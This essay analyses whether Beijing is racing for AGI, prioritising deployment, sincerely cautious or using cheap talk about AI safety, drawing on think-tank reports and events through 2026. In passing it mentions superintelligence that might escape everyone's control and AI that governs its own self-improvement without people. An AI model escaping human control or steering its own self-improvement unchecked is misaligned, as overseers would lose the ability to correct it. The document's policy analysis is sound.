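Analysts have drawn four conclusions from the same speeches, plans and incidents. Some think Beijing is already racing for AGI, and others that it mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. Some believe its caution is real and that it would accept limits that also bound Washington, while sceptics think it talks about caution because it is behind and the talk commits it to nothing. These views can overlap. A government could race for AGI while professing caution it doesn't feel, or be cautious about AGI partly because it cares more about using AI in industry.

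### Beijing is already racing for AGI

The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that China is racing. It says Chinese leaders see frontier research and the spread of AI as "mutually reinforcing, not competing", and concludes that "AGI is now written into China's operating system for modernization". Many analysts had treated the two as alternatives, and so took each new plan for AI in factories as a sign that Beijing was not racing.

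CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also describes a race and calls AGI "a goal shared by other Chinese companies, institutes, and the national government". Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, gave this view some support in February 2025, when he wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was moving from weak to strong AI and was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". A month earlier, the Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years.

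The best objection is that China's spending doesn't look like that of a country racing for AGI. ChinaTalk set out the arguments in early 2025 as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic points out that the Bank of China's money would also pay for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. When MIIT listed AGI alongside the metaverse in a funding round, its projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

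The Believer blames American export controls for China's small clusters. But by some estimates China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, scattered across many sites, and a government in a hurry would probably have concentrated some of them. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

The Believers had a better reply in 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. An article in The Wire China then called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's focus on deployment that China was "not AGI-pilled". (To be AGI-pilled is to believe that AGI is possible and probably only years away.) The reply is convincing about the companies, which could hardly have built such models without trying to reach the frontier, but less convincing about the government. Jamestown's argument also has a weakness, because if plans for AI in factories count as pursuit of AGI,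 it is hard to think of a Chinese policy that would count as evidence against a race.

### Beijing mainly wants AI in use

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025) that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target or started anything like the Manhattan Project. They saw the real race as one between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation at home.

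*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) gives three reasons for Beijing's lack of urgency. Chinese officials are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI. They don't assume that the first country to build it would win everything. And they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits depend on how well a country uses it. Chan remarks that "Nobody 'won' the internet" and compares AI Plus to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy.

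*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, reaches the same conclusion. It cites the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body, where some delegates supported an AGI "moonshot" in 2023 but most saw AGI as a distant goal a year later. Brookings, where Chan works, likewise describes Chinese developers as racing to make other kinds of progress.

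One objection is that these analysts may miss relevant work because they look for the wrong words. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, writing in ChinaTalk, calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", but warns that Chinese laboratories can pursue self-improvement without calling it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, but presented the work in the language of AI Plus. MiniMax, which many Chinese developers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

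Chan replies that if Beijing were hiding a crash programme, it would probably have stopped executives and city governments from talking so openly about AGI. Chan also argues that a government racing for AGI would import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take over computing power from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and close its best models to foreigners. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these things.

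Pooling computing power is the best of the three tests, because a government that expected a long race might also turn away American chips to help Huawei, and might keep models open so that foreign programmers improve them. But even if Beijing passed all three tests, the results would show only how it acts while it thinks there is plenty of time. At a Washington event that Rinehart describes, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University suggested that Xi would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable" if he believed what American laboratories say about AI. Xi's calm might mean that he doesn't believe them yet.

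### Beijing's caution is real

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also see "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks". In *TIME*, Brian Tse (2025), the founder of Concordia AI, attacked the "flawed logic" that Americans needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast on which Tse was interviewed, had noticed that American discussions often assumed China would never slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes the same assumption, that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

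Two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, come closest to saying that China should accept limits. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, they called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it, according to *MAD problem*, a magazine article on Chinese and American attempts to agree on guardrails. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said. Xue advises the Chinese government, so officials have probably heard the argument, but neither scholar was speaking for the government.

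Other Chinese experts propose more limited cooperation. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has published a proposal to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". This would let both countries exchange warnings while building ever more capable models. An article in China-US Focus argues that strategic trust over AI is unrealistic and only limited cooperation on risks is feasible. These experts support the view that Chinese concern is real, but not the claim that Beijing would accept a ceiling.

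Chinese concern about AI safety could still grow stronger. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the danger of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s. Chan says energy security alone can't explain why China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance. AI safety might follow the same course if officials came to see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. But China could fight climate change by building solar panels and electric cars, which made it richer and less dependent on imported oil, while holding back a frontier model offers no such reward.

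Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, makes the best case against expecting restraint in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about "control and speed", where control means the Party's command over information, data and social order. The security ministry and the CAC press for control, and the economic planners and MIIT for speed. A smaller community worries about frontier risks but seems to have much less institutional power. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so foreigners can easily mistake one concern for the other. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) likewise warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

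Those who believe in Chinese caution can reply that a Party obsessed with control has more to fear than most governments from AI that nobody controls. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Beijing's vision as opposed to a form of AGI in which models train themselves into a superintelligence beyond human control. It adds that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies. That motive is selfish, but it could support a real limit on AI development. But an official with this motive would also want the Party to own the most powerful AI it could control, and might be slow to admit that AI that powerful could not be controlled.

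### Beijing's caution is cheap talk

A country that can't win a race loses nothing by calling for restraint. Such calls make China look responsible and might persuade the leading country to slow down. On this view, Chinese officials would stop making these calls as soon as a Chinese company took the lead.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from Lee, who does not accuse Chinese leaders of insincerity. Chen Yixin's essay on the dangers of AI proposed responding with stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, but not with slower development. Lee also finds little sign in public military doctrine of a constituency for restraint. *MAD problem* applies the suspicion to both countries, arguing that neither wants to slow its own development and risk giving the other an advantage.

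Beijing's conduct in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this theory. If Chinese officials talked about danger mainly to slow the Americans, they should have welcomed Dario Amodei's call for American companies to slow down, because even a brief slowdown would have helped Chinese companies catch up. Instead, the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering. Experts told the *Global Times* that both sides in the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

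A more careful sceptic could answer that Beijing feared how Washington would use the danger, since the more dangerous AI seems, the easier it is to justify denying chips to a rival. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to CCTV, had warned that safety talks might become another attempt at containment. On this reading, Beijing talks about safety only when doing so doesn't threaten its access to chips.

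The theory also implies that Chinese warnings should fade as China catches up. They haven't so far. *Qiushi* printed its sentence on human survival four months after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. But China was still behind in November, and *Qiushi*'s editors gave up little by publishing the article, so this is only weak evidence against the sceptics. Warnings that continued after a Chinese laboratory took the lead would be stronger evidence.

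### Whether AGI looks close from Beijing

The dispute about racing is partly about timelines. A leader who expects AGI in twenty years can let companies compete and wait for better Chinese chips, but one who expects it in two has to act now. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence in early 2025 that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Chan found none a year later, and noted that Chinese technology leaders gave longer timelines than their American counterparts. One senior DeepSeek researcher had spoken of AI taking over human work in 10 to 20 years.

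Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new result into a story about whether AGI is close, while Chinese leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If Sheehan is right, it is hard to predict from Chinese leaders' current doubts how they would respond to an American acceleration. The acceleration would itself be strong evidence, and leaders with no settled view might change their minds faster than leaders who had spent years arguing that AGI was a fantasy.

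In November 2026, Jacques Thibodeau, who writes online as jacquesthibs, gave his impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming, or already are, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect machines to match people but don't seriously expect artificial superintelligence (ASI), machines that far surpass them. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, expressed a similar view in September 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2030 AI might surpass people in one or several respects but would probably still fall far short in many. Alibaba's Wu Yongming is an exception, as he calls superintelligence the ultimate goal.

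The distinction matters because the two beliefs lead to different policies. AGI without superintelligence would be something like a vast supply of skilled workers. A government would want it soon, could expect to manage it, and could catch up if a rival had it first. Superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage or escape everyone's control, so believing in it strengthens both the case for racing and the case for stopping. A Chinese leadership that shared the companies' outlook would have reasons to hurry and few reasons to accept a limit on AI capabilities. But Thibodeau is describing companies, not the leadership, and adds that opinion can shift quickly.

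### Whether first place is decisive

In the worked example above, China's choice depended heavily on how much coming second was worth, and analysts disagree about how Beijing sees that. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who said that once someone has proved a technical path, "Chinese teams can rapidly replicate and even outperform in specific areas". Yao's examples were electric cars and manufacturing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to reuse American work on the hard problems of alignment and security. Chorzempa also thinks they are keener on AGI and recursive self-improvement than most analysts believe, which shows that believing in AGI doesn't require believing that the first to build it wins.

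Sheehan accepts that the two countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma but doubts that superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage". He reports that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the AI race has no finish line and that competitors can copy whatever the leader builds. It cites America's nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years.

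The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because four years is a long time if AI progress is accelerating, and spies helped the Soviet Union shorten its wait. Chinese leaders who are relaxed about second place today might also become alarmed within weeks if American companies stopped releasing their best models, since fast followers would have little to copy.

Some Chinese researchers already feel pressed to race, for their own reasons. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who writes low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, expects AI to match him within a year. In a September 2026 post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), he wrote that if he slowed his work, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded. He also said that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI cheaply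 with everyone, and that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems.

### Whether 通用人工智能 means AGI

Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both argue that when the Politburo used this term in 2023, it meant general-purpose AI. Their main evidence is a *People's Daily* article that followed the meeting and contrasted general AI with specialised systems. But the passage Chan quotes says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise and make inferences in a human-like way. That is close to what Americans mean by AGI, except that it includes no claim about when AGI will arrive. The article is therefore better evidence about expected timelines than about what the term means.

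Chan's essay came out a month before the Five-Year Plan, whose wording supports Qian's argument that the term now means AGI. But Chinese officials may not mean the same thing by AGI as Americans do. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in 2025, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense, act on and adjust to its physical and social surroundings. Qian predicts that if Beijing decides to race towards AGI, it will not rush to build the purely software-based intelligence that American laboratories imagine. Much of the money might go to robots, so foreigners could mistake the race for industrial policy.

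### Which loss the Party fears more

Hardly anyone claims that the Party is indifferent to losing control of AI, but observers disagree about whether it fears that more than falling behind. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo carried by The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. Officials who trust these methods will see loss of control as a policing problem and falling behind as the greater danger.

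Ignorance of the Western argument probably isn't the explanation. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of how more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources covered four Western essays relevant to advanced AI. Most of the coverage summarised the essays as urgent and credible, though it often avoided US-China competition and Party control. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong also sees shared concern about where the arms race might lead, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*. But people who share a concern can still give it different priority. Public evidence favours Lee's ranking, in which political control comes first, technological strength supports it, and the risk of a rogue frontier model has the weakest advocates.

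### What changed in 2026

The belief that China isn't interested in AGI lost the most credibility. Thompson wrote in September that this certainty "is weakening", citing leaked remarks from a closed investor meeting in May, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, showed his devotion to building AGI. Chinese researchers were also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement without people. All this evidence is about laboratories, and the narrower claim that the state has no crash programme still stood at the end of the year.

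Kimi K3 had a similar effect on beliefs about the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier only weeks before, and a contributor to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said it had ended the illusion that America was pulling away. K3 made it harder to dismiss Chinese caution as the excuse of a country that had no chance in the race. It also supported the fast followers' confidence, until the November chip rule threatened the overseas computing that some of them rely on.

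The result of Chan's test of openness is now less certain. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that laboratory leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, but suggested that the consensus for open weights might be less durable than those leaders believed. Beijing's draft export controls in October suggest that Asia Society was right to doubt the consensus would last.

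Events also weakened the case that China is racing. Jamestown had predicted more prescriptive targets for computing, model capability and the use of agents, yet the Five-Year Plan set no deadline for AGI and ordered only studies of very large computing clusters. The year's evidence for Chinese caution was mixed, with Beijing's hostile reaction in September followed by *Qiushi*'s warning in November. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, judged that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

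### What each reading predicts

Few of these analysts say what Beijing would do in the first months after an American acceleration, but their arguments imply different answers.

| If Beijing... | Its first moves would be to... | Evidence against this reading |
|---|---|---|
| is already racing for AGI | set targets for model capability, pool chips in a few laboratories and close the best models | Chips stay scattered among competing companies |
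| mainly wants AI in use | keep to the AI Plus targets, protect domestic chipmakers and let companies copy what they can | Officials take chips from paying customers for frontier research |
| is sincerely cautious | offer Washington equal limits with inspections, and tighten the licensing of its own frontier models | It refuses equal limits that both sides can verify |
| is talking cheaply | repeat its calls for human control while Chinese laboratories go as fast as their chips allow | It delays a leading Chinese model at real cost, with no scandal to force it |

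Some likely moves would fit several readings. In one scenario from ChinaTalk, a powerful open model frightens officials into checking later models' cyber capabilities before release. A cautious government would do that, but so would one that wanted to keep those capabilities to itself as a weapon. A foreign ministry statement about human control would not help tell the readings apart, since we would expect one under every reading.

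Orders about chips would be more informative, because someone has to give the chips up. If officials moved Alibaba's and Tencent's computing power into one laboratory, foreign cloud customers and rival developers would probably notice within weeks. A government content with AI Plus, or one seeking a joint limit, would have little reason to do this. The absence of such an order would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might be cautious, content to follow, or still arguing about whose chips to take.
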